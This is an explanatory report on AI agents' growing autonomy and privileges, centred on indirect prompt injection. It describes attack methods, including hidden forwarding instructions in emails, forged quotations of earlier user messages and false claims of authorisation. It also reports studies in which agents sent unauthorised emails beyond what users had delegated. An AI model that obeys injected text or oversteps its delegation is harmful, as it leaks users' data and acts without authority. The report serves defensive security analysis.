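# AI agents with growing autonomy, and why combining their privileges creates security risk

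## What is an AI agent, and how do enterprise, coding and client-facing agents differ?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool, reads the result and chooses again. A language model on its own, like the one behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more. An agent built around the same model can search a mailbox, change a company's code or refund a customer, often without anyone checking each step. To do this, it needs access to several systems at once, and the people who built those systems mostly did not plan for a language model passing data and requests between them. This creates a security risk because text the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a code comment, can change how it uses its access.

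Until fairly recently, there was no widely agreed definition of "agent". In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls that he asked for definitions on Twitter and received 211, which Google's Gemini model sorted into 13 groups. He eventually settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. Business people often use the word to mean roughly a replacement for a member of staff instead, and the answers to a survey of companies' "agent strategies" may reflect that meaning.

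The engineers' definition is incomplete for security purposes. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, defines an agent as a tuple, A = (M, T, E, P): the model, the tools available to it, the environment in which the tools run, and the agent's authority and privileges. Willison's sentence covers M and T. According to Goel, the danger comes mostly from P. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum that the task requires and the tool calls carry the excess authority, particularly when untrusted text influences which calls the model makes.

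### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same loop works for an office assistant, for example when an employee asks it whether the firm has paid its printing company's last invoice.

1. The software around the model (developers call it the harness) assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive at this step. It holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the employee's question.
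2. The harness sends the context to the model, and the model returns text. This time the text is a tool call: a request to search the mailbox for the printer's name.
3. The harness runs the search. It attaches a stored credential for the mail server, which the model never needs to see, and the server sends back the matching messages.
4. The harness adds those messages to the context and sends the whole thing, now longer, to the model again. The model finds an invoice number in one of the emails and asks for a second tool, a lookup in the accounts ledger.
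5. The cycle repeats until the model returns text with no tool call in it. That text is the answer, and the employee reads it.

So the model never touches the mailbox or the ledger. It writes text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into action.

The context also keeps growing. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the model receives everything the agent has read so far. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the text gets too long for the model, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. Until then, an email that the agent opened at its third step is still in the prompt at its fortieth.

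Codex gives each item in the initial prompt a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The model is meant to follow this ranking, but no separate program enforces it. Codex runs the tool that executes commands on the user's computer in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks those commands can reach. The sandbox covers only that tool, so tools that the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own guardrails, as Bolin writes.

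### Tools, connectors and credentials

A tool is a function the agent can call, such as the mail search in the invoice example. Some tools can do far more than others. Bolin's sample list for Codex includes both a weather forecast and a shell, which can run almost any command on the computer.

A connector is software that links an agent to an outside system and gives it tools for using that system. A calendar connector, for example, might have one tool for reading appointments and another for creating them. Developers used to write a new connector for every pairing of application and data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces these one-off connectors. The MCP documentation compares it to a USB-C port and gives the example of an assistant that can access its user's Google Calendar and notes. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released MCP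 in November 2024 and about a year later gave it to a foundation that OpenAI and others also back, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026).

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now very widely used. Its July 2026 release announcement reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Those downloads include every automated reinstall, so they are a poor guide to how many agents are at work. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, gives a more concrete figure in the same announcement, saying that agents now make nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries each month.

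The announcement also includes a sample tool call, a search for "otters". The request contains the tool's name, the search term, the protocol version, and the name and version of the calling application. It doesn't record which passage of the context led the model to make the call. The receiving system can check a call's credential, but a call prompted by a stranger's email can look identical to one the employee wanted. The July release tightened the handling of credentials, for example by barring software from reusing one issuer's credentials with another. This helps prevent theft and mix-ups, but it doesn't stop a call that has valid authorisation but was not requested by anyone with authority.

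The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them based on its own reading of the context. It states that a person "should" always be able to deny a call, which in a technical standard is a recommendation, not a requirement. Application developers decide how to design the approval screen and whether to include one.

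A privilege is something a system lets the holder of a credential read or do. Reading your own calendar and reading everybody's are separate privileges. Organisations sometimes grant agents broader access than they need, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Its examples are a calendar bot that can see all meeting data, when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

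A credential is the password, key or token that proves to a system that a caller may use certain privileges. Agents often act through a particular user's credentials, or through accounts and tokens that belong to no person, according to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*. *Agentic AI* (2025), from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, notes that non-personal accounts may have no login session for anybody to watch. Where the credential is stored also matters. In the invoice example, the harness holds it and uses it for one purpose. In one of Goel's scenarios, the keys are in the settings of the machine where a coding agent works, and every command the agent runs can read them.

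A trust boundary is a line between systems or parties where someone should check the data and requests that cross it. At a bank counter, for example, a customer can write anything on a withdrawal slip, but the teller checks the account before handing over cash. The agent's context has no such boundary inside it, so the employee's question, the firm's own ledger, a stranger's email and the tool descriptions written by a connector's maker all end up in one continuous text. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

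Prompt injection is text from someone without authority over the agent that the model follows as if it were an instruction. For example, a delivery notice might contain a line that gets an email assistant to forward the rest of the mailbox. The injection is direct when the attacker types it to the agent, and indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as the delivery notice. If the model ignores the text, it is only an attempted injection. Models follow some of these instructions because they process instructions, requests and retrieved text as a single stream, as Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* explains.

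### OWASP's types of agent

All agents share this loop, so a useful classification must be based on the work they do. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* (2026) divides agents by role into enterprise, coding, client-facing, personal, and infrastructure or operations agents. The first three differ a good deal in whom they serve and whom they can harm.

| Type | Who gives it work | Whose text it reads | Privileges it usually holds | Who bears the harm if it errs |
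|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Employees, or a trigger such as an arriving email | Colleagues, suppliers, anyone who can email the company | Mail, documents and contracts, sometimes payments | The company, its staff, its business partners |
| Coding | Developers | Colleagues, plus strangers who write packages, documentation and proposed changes | Running commands, editing code, network access, sometimes releasing software | The company and everyone who runs its software |
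| Client-facing | Customers, or anyone who opens the chat | Those same people, plus the company's help pages and records | Account lookups, bookings and returns, sometimes refunds | Other customers, and the company |

Enterprise agents work on a company's internal business. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a purchasing agent that has been given broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". Enterprise agents differ in whose permissions they use. An office assistant may use those of the employee who makes the request, such as the one who asks for a summary of an email thread in Sotiropoulos (2026), *Agentic Security*. The assistant can then reach only what that employee can, though for a senior manager this may be nearly everything. Goel describes an agent with its own company-wide credentials, which will fetch private source code for an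 employee who has no access to it. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Coding agents take their tasks from developers, who are usually insiders, but much of what the agents read comes from outside. A typical project uses packages written by strangers, and anyone can propose changes to an open-source project. Goel's coding agent needs a shell to run tests, so removing the shell would defeat the agent's purpose. A second agent in the same paper is more tightly sandboxed but can start the automated pipeline that tests and releases the company's software. Because the pipeline runs with production credentials, the agent indirectly has access to far more than its sandbox contains. Mistakes can also spread beyond the company, since bad code in a widely used package reaches every application that depends on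 it.

A client-facing agent takes instructions from people outside the organisation's trust boundary. An airline or a bank can't vet everyone who opens the chat window, so direct prompt injection matters much more here than it does for an assistant that only employees can use. Even an agent with seemingly modest privileges, such as scheduling appointments and processing returns (OWASP's examples from 2025), may hold a credential that opens every account because it serves all customers. Each customer should see only their own account, so the organisation needs a control that doesn't rely on the model's judgement to restrict each conversation to the right record. In the Australian Signals Directorate's support scenario, an agent that sorts customer tickets can retrieve account information, and it runs alongside billing and refund agents with little separation. An attacker who compromises a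 scheduling component moves from the first agent to the others, and so from reading data to moving money.

Personal agents serve one individual, often on a work device and without the employer's approval, so the company may not know which of its data they can reach. Infrastructure agents manage cloud systems, monitoring and software deployment. They have few users, who are technical, but extensive privileges. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has write access across the file system. The same access lets the agent delete firewall logs if a malicious insider includes that instruction in the request.

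Coding agents account for 28 of the 53 agent projects in OWASP's survey of the code-sharing site GitHub, according to VPN Central. The survey covers only public projects and leaves out agents that companies build privately for their staff or customers, so it doesn't measure which type is most common in use.

These types also overlap. Goel's enterprise agent fetches source code for developers, and a coding agent becomes something like an office assistant once its owner adds a mail connector. OWASP treats autonomy as separate from agent type, according to *OWASP Releases AI Security Report* (Cyber Security News, 2026), which adds that supervised, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous agents can do very different amounts of damage.

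## How much do agents now do without a human?

People call an agent more autonomous when it takes on longer tasks, needs fewer approvals, or starts work without being asked. The office assistant that looks up invoices, for example, could reconcile a whole year's invoices instead of finding one. It could pay the printing company without showing anyone the amount. Or it could start work whenever an invoice arrives by email.

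Longer tasks, fewer approvals and automatic starts can come separately. An agent may work for hours but stop for permission before every payment, while an agent triggered by an incoming email may finish in ten seconds. The three changes also create different risks. During a longer task, the agent usually reads more text from more places. With fewer approvals, a person has fewer chances to notice a bad step. When an incoming email starts the work, a stranger chooses when the agent runs and some of the text it reads.

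### Five levels of autonomy

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, rated 30 prominent agents on a scale of five autonomy levels. The scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) and names each level after the user's role. For the invoice job, the levels would look roughly like this:

1. **Operator.** The user makes the decisions, and the agent carries out single steps such as a mailbox search.
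2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent plan the job together and divide the work.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads, and asks the user for facts or preferences along the way.
4. **Approver.** The agent does the whole job, and the user only confirms certain steps, such as the payment.
5. **Observer.** The agent does everything, and the user can watch.

The scale mostly measures how much human approval an agent needs, so a level 5 agent may be doing a small task or a large one, and either a person or an email may have started it.

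The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, such as its tools, approval steps and safety tests. They used public documents, websites and demos, and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers didn't test how the agents behave, so each rating depends on what the company has published. The Index describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025 and leaves out tools companies build only for internal use.

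The AI Agent Index also differs from OWASP in grouping agents by how people interact with them rather than by the work they do. It covers 12 chat agents, 5 browser agents (which click and type on web pages) and 13 enterprise platforms (on which businesses build their own agents). It counts Claude Code and Codex as chat agents, though OWASP classes them as coding agents, and it excludes tools that can only code. It has no separate category for client-facing agents. Some products are hard to place even within this scheme. For example, the paper discusses Browser Use with the browser agents, but the Index's website lists it under enterprise.

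Chat agents mostly operate at levels 1 to 3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt. ChatGPT Agent goes up to level 4, but it asks the user to confirm sensitive steps such as a checkout. Browser agents operate at levels 4 to 5. For example, once a user sends a request to Perplexity's Comet, they can't easily step in until it finishes.

An enterprise agent operates at autonomy level 1 or 2 while an employee configures it, choosing its tools and triggers, but often runs at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. A company could therefore supervise an agent closely while building it but barely monitor it after deployment. Twenty of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop the agent. On some enterprise platforms, the only options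 are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some of the developers may well test privately, but a customer deciding whether to connect an agent to company email can't see the results or compare products.

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, only four of the 13 agents with what the researchers consider frontier levels of autonomy disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. The four are ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For most of the others, a buyer has at best an evaluation of the underlying model, which doesn't cover the tools and permissions the developer added.

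Makers of enterprise products disclose the least about safety, with no public information in 66% of the safety fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. They more often publish compliance certificates such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects data, but these don't measure how often an agent follows instructions hidden in an email.

The same page states that autonomy levels are rising as releases accelerate. The Index is weak evidence for a rise in autonomy, since it is a snapshot and the 2024 edition used different selection criteria and mostly different fields. It does show that 24 of the 30 products launched or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025, so companies can now buy many more highly autonomous agents than before. Finding out whether people let those agents do more would require usage data.

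### Longer tasks

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and times them, then runs agents on the same tasks. It fits a curve to each agent's success rate as the tasks get longer. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for a task, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

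Time horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test contained few tasks that long and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

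METR published new measurements last November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal credits The Information for the figures.

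The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings were systematically off. They also need careful interpretation because, as Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), tasks barely get harder for AI models between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

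Agents do much worse on everyday work than on these tests, where each task is self-contained and software can grade the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the figure for Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

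OpenAI also reports that its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own, as Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The two findings are compatible, because an agent that succeeds about half the time on a task of a few hours may be dependable only on much shorter ones. And when the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

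People also step in during long tasks that succeed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. eWeek describes those hours as the time a person would need, while Fortune (2026) describes them as the time the agents took, which would make the tasks considerably bigger.

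### What coding agents do in practice

Most of the evidence on agent use concerns coding agents, which also account for much of that use. Coding agents made up just over half of the tools in OWASP's project survey, including the five fastest-growing, according to Help Net Security. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of 998,481 sampled tool calls by customers who build on the company's models.

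Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works in a single turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. So only a small number of people were handing over much longer jobs.

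Experienced users approve fewer steps one by one. By default, Claude Code asks before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and the share passes 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and intervening when needed, though that works only if the person is watching at the right moment. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, which must make it harder to follow any of them closely.

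This comparison is between newer and more experienced users, so it doesn't prove that approvals are falling among all users. Inside Anthropic, though, human interventions did fall over time, from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Longer tasks and fewer interventions have gone together at this one company, whose staff know the tool unusually well.

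Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change or which commands to run. A harmful tool call would usually be an execution decision, and agents already make most of those.

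The kind of work also changed. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying it and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and writing roughly doubled to about 20%. So some "coding" agents are doing the work of infrastructure or office agents, and may need those agents' privileges.

### Who starts the work

Event triggers are most common in enterprise products. Staufer and colleagues list six of the 30 agents as able to start on an event, such as a new email or a database change, and then run without human involvement. The six are OpenAI's AgentKit and the agents from Glean, Google, IBM, Microsoft and n8n. The count is probably higher, because the list omits HubSpot's Breeze, which they also describe as starting on data changes.

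Anthropic's February study shows that customers either use or test agents this way, though Anthropic couldn't tell which. One of the most autonomous groups of tool calls came from agents that monitor email and alert staff to urgent messages. Claude rated this group 7.5 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk.

About 73% of the sampled tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower, although customers might also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but a single email may be enough for an attacker to obtain confidential data.

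None of this measures whether event-triggered work is growing. Anthropic's June study excludes non-interactive use, where most event-triggered work would appear, and reports that such use is a substantial share of activity. The supply of enterprise agent products that can run on event triggers has clearly grown. For coding agents, the evidence is stronger for longer tasks and, among experienced users, fewer approvals.

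Outsiders have always started the work of client-facing agents, because every conversation begins with a customer's message. There is much less evidence about the other two kinds of autonomy. Customer service accounted for no more than a few percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample, though some agents that sort customer requests scored above 6 for autonomy. The sample understates how many companies use such agents, since a coding agent may make dozens of calls for every one that a support agent makes. Neither that study nor the Index tracks client-facing agents over time, so neither shows whether these agents now handle longer cases or issue more refunds without a member of staff. Customers may not know they are dealing with an agent. Of the 30 products in the Index, 21 have no documented practice of disclosing this by default, and enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure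 to the businesses that deploy them.

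## Why can a language model not reliably tell instructions from data?

An agent's context is one continuous text, so developers have to train the model to give some parts more authority than others. This training works fairly well, but it only makes the model more likely to obey the right source, and an attacker can search for wording that defeats it.

### One sequence of tokens

Suppose the office assistant is looking for the printing company's invoice and opens an email with a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) formalised this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

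1. The harness adds the email to the context and puts a short marker before it to show that it came from a tool. The other parts have markers for their own roles.
2. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a number. The role markers become tokens too.
3. The model calculates from the whole sequence how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model calculates again.

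Any token in the sequence can affect the calculation in step 3. This allows the model to use an email to answer a question, but it also means that a line hidden in the email by a stranger can lead to a tool call.

Role markers began as a formatting trick. An early model given "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?", according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). Users got better answers by writing prompts like a script, with a name before each speaker's lines. Developers later replaced the names with reserved markers that users can't insert, and came to rely on the markers for security as well.

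### A learned ranking

Developers call the ranking of roles the instruction hierarchy, and OpenAI's current version puts tool results below the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the i-th role's instructions allow, counting from the top. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

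For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

This rule only settles conflicts, and the hidden line in the email may not conflict with anything. The assistant could answer the invoice question and also forward the mailbox. Read literally, the rule allows both unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids forwarding. Under a stricter rule, the model would never treat text in a tool result as an instruction. Zverev and colleagues formalised this as the separation of instructions from data, which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes as a related property.

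The ranking is also coarse. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five levels of privilege, and developers fix these levels during training. The firm's own ledger and a stranger's email both arrive as tool results, so their markers give them the same rank.

To teach the hierarchy to GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues gave it tasks with a simple high-priority instruction, such as including a certain word in every answer. A second model drafted, tested and revised a lower-priority message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break that instruction. A short program graded the answers, and training made passing answers more likely. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

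The trained model also resisted 100% of the attacks in a fixed set of prompt injections, up from 44%. However, people paid to keep revising their attacks still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks like those used in training, down from 36.2%. When the researchers trained an automated attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate rose.

Ye and colleagues studied models' internal activity to see why the ranking fails. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers, then trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from that activity. Because only the markers differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. The researchers then took real user messages and relabelled them as tool results. Across four models, the classifier still assigned "user" an average probability of 76–88% and "tool" no more than 20%. If the models relied on the markers, it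 should have rated these messages as almost entirely tool text.

So a stranger who can't insert the user's marker can still write like a user. In another experiment, an agent had to summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. The researchers framed the same command in 212 ways. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated it most like user text.

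The four models in the classifier test have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may keep better track of sources. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks. That would help explain why OpenAI's trained model did so well on a fixed set of attacks and worse against people who adapted theirs. But it also resisted kinds of attack missing from its training, so it had learned to do more than recognise familiar ones. Training on more examples doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

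### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Web developers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose an airline's website builds a query by pasting in whatever surname a customer types. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead can change the query, and perhaps read everyone's bookings. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats whatever the customer typed as a surname, even if it is valid SQL.

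David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. In David C's example, a recruitment system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve them. Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to ignore instructions in it, or scan it for known attacks, but these measures all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make.

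The two cases also differ because a database only has to store or match a surname, while the recruiter wants the CV to influence the model's answer. Even if the model ignored every command in the CV, it would still have to decide how much of the rest to believe.

David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only make attacks less likely and limit the damage, mainly by using conventional software to restrict what the agent can do. David C warns that the history of SQL injection could be repeated. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protection, and safer defaults became common only after a decade of breaches.

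The article concludes only that there is a "good chance" prompt injection will never have a complete fix, and its argument concerns current language models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) goes further and calls prevention "impossible in the general case". A commenter objected that the research behind this statement concerned a different kind of attack, and that other model designs might keep trusted and untrusted tokens apart.

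Researchers have tried changes of this kind. Guo and colleagues describe a proposal by Wu and others to give every token a learned signal that indicates the role of its source. This gives the model better information about where text came from, but the model still has to learn to act on it.

### When the right answer depends on context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that even a model that never lost track of its sources could be fooled. They give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. If the approval is false, the email can fool an agent without containing a hidden command, but an agent that ignored all such statements would ignore genuine approvals too.

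Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's first premise is that whether an action is appropriate depends on its context. They take this from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, a patient's test results can properly go to their doctor but not to their employer. The second premise is that a useful agent must act on some of what outsiders tell it. The third is that an attacker can supply a false context, and the agent can't verify every claim before it has to decide. They conclude that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests.

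Some real attacks rely on false context. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 email that looked like a routine follow-up about staffing and claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to process employee records. The attack worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests. OpenAI compares detecting such an email to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to do so.

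Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's injection detectors on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which was either a claim that the assistant already had permission to reply or just an invitation to reply. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was deliberately difficult, since the emails avoided the usual vocabulary of injections and the detectors had no access to what the user had authorised.

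The researchers then gave the emails to agents whose users had asked only for something like a summary. Llama 3.3 70B sent an email in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% without it. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injections, did so in 88.2% and 85.1% of cases, respectively. The false claim added only three or four percentage points, so most of these errors came from agents exceeding their instructions without any deception. The agents also had standing instructions to send appropriate emails without checking with the user first.

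Attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker could adapt them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails meant to make an agent running on the same model send an unauthorised message, and revised them using feedback from a judge model. In each of 150 scenarios, it had three separate runs of up to 15 attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Without further changes, the best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

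The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The agent then treated the forged message as the user's own instruction. Ye and colleagues found a similar confusion over sources. A mail system could check the user's sent folder for the quoted message, so the 96.7% figure is better evidence of how an agent behaves without that check than of a permanent weakness.

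The researchers also told the attacker to use only persuasion, such as arguing that a delay would harm the user, and not to invent permission. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their success rate reached 79.0% against GPT-5.2, but some of the successful emails claimed permission anyway.

Context can also help an agent refuse requests that the user hasn't authorized. In 300 scenarios with no deception, three models carried out 30–36% of the requests that fell outside what the user had delegated. When the agent could see one to ten earlier legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for the other two.

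Another 100 scenarios combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised message to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of them, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the others.

### Does "always" follow?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that an agent can't reliably handle both genuine and fraudulent requests if they look the same to it. Suppose the office assistant receives an email saying that the printing company's bank details have changed. The email may be genuine or fraudulent, and everything the agent can see is the same in both cases. Let p be the probability that the agent pays into the new account. If the email is fraudulent, the agent wrongly pays with probability p. If it is genuine, the agent wrongly blocks the payment with probability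 1 − p. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. This limit also applies to a more capable model with the same information.

The proof is correct, but it applies only when the two cases look identical to the agent. The paper's appendix states that some deployments may have no such pair, and that further verification can remove the ambiguity. For example, the firm could call the printing company on a number it already has. The proof therefore doesn't support "always" for every agent. The authors argue that this ambiguity will become more common as agents become fully autonomous. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

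The theorem also treats both mistakes alike, though their consequences can be very different. If the assistant holds every payment to a new account until someone has checked it, genuine suppliers wait a day or so and the fraudster is not paid. The theorem is not specific to language models. An accounts clerk with the same email and no telephone to check it would face the same choice. OpenAI makes a similar comparison with customer service staff who can issue refunds. Their employer expects some customers to mislead them, so it limits how much they can give away.

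### Making attacks rare

Developers mostly accept that they can't guarantee protection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025), but it was optimistic that finding attacks and responding quickly would greatly reduce the risk in practice (The Decoder).

Good evidence supports that optimism. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and it now trains its models against its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. According to Schneier on Security, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in only 2.0% of cases on one benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios with Opus 5 as a browser agent.

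These results are compatible with David C's argument. A parameterised query protects against every possible input, while a success rate describes only the attacks somebody tried. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random, and can keep trying until something works.

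The single sequence of tokens and the theorem both still allow successful attacks to be rare. A model can learn to resist nearly all attacks, and a firm can have its agent refuse doubtful requests if it accepts the delays. Whether a small remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could gain direct use of the agent's tools, and to consider not using a language model at all if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

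## Why is a combination of tools riskier than each tool alone?

When a hidden instruction gets past the model's training, the damage depends on what the agent's tools can do together. An agent that can both read and send email can forward a whole mailbox to a stranger. It couldn't do this with either tool alone, because it needs one to get the messages and the other to send them out. Programmers ran into an early version of this problem in the 1970s, with a program that had more authority than its users.

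### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in a company directory, so Hardy and colleagues gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

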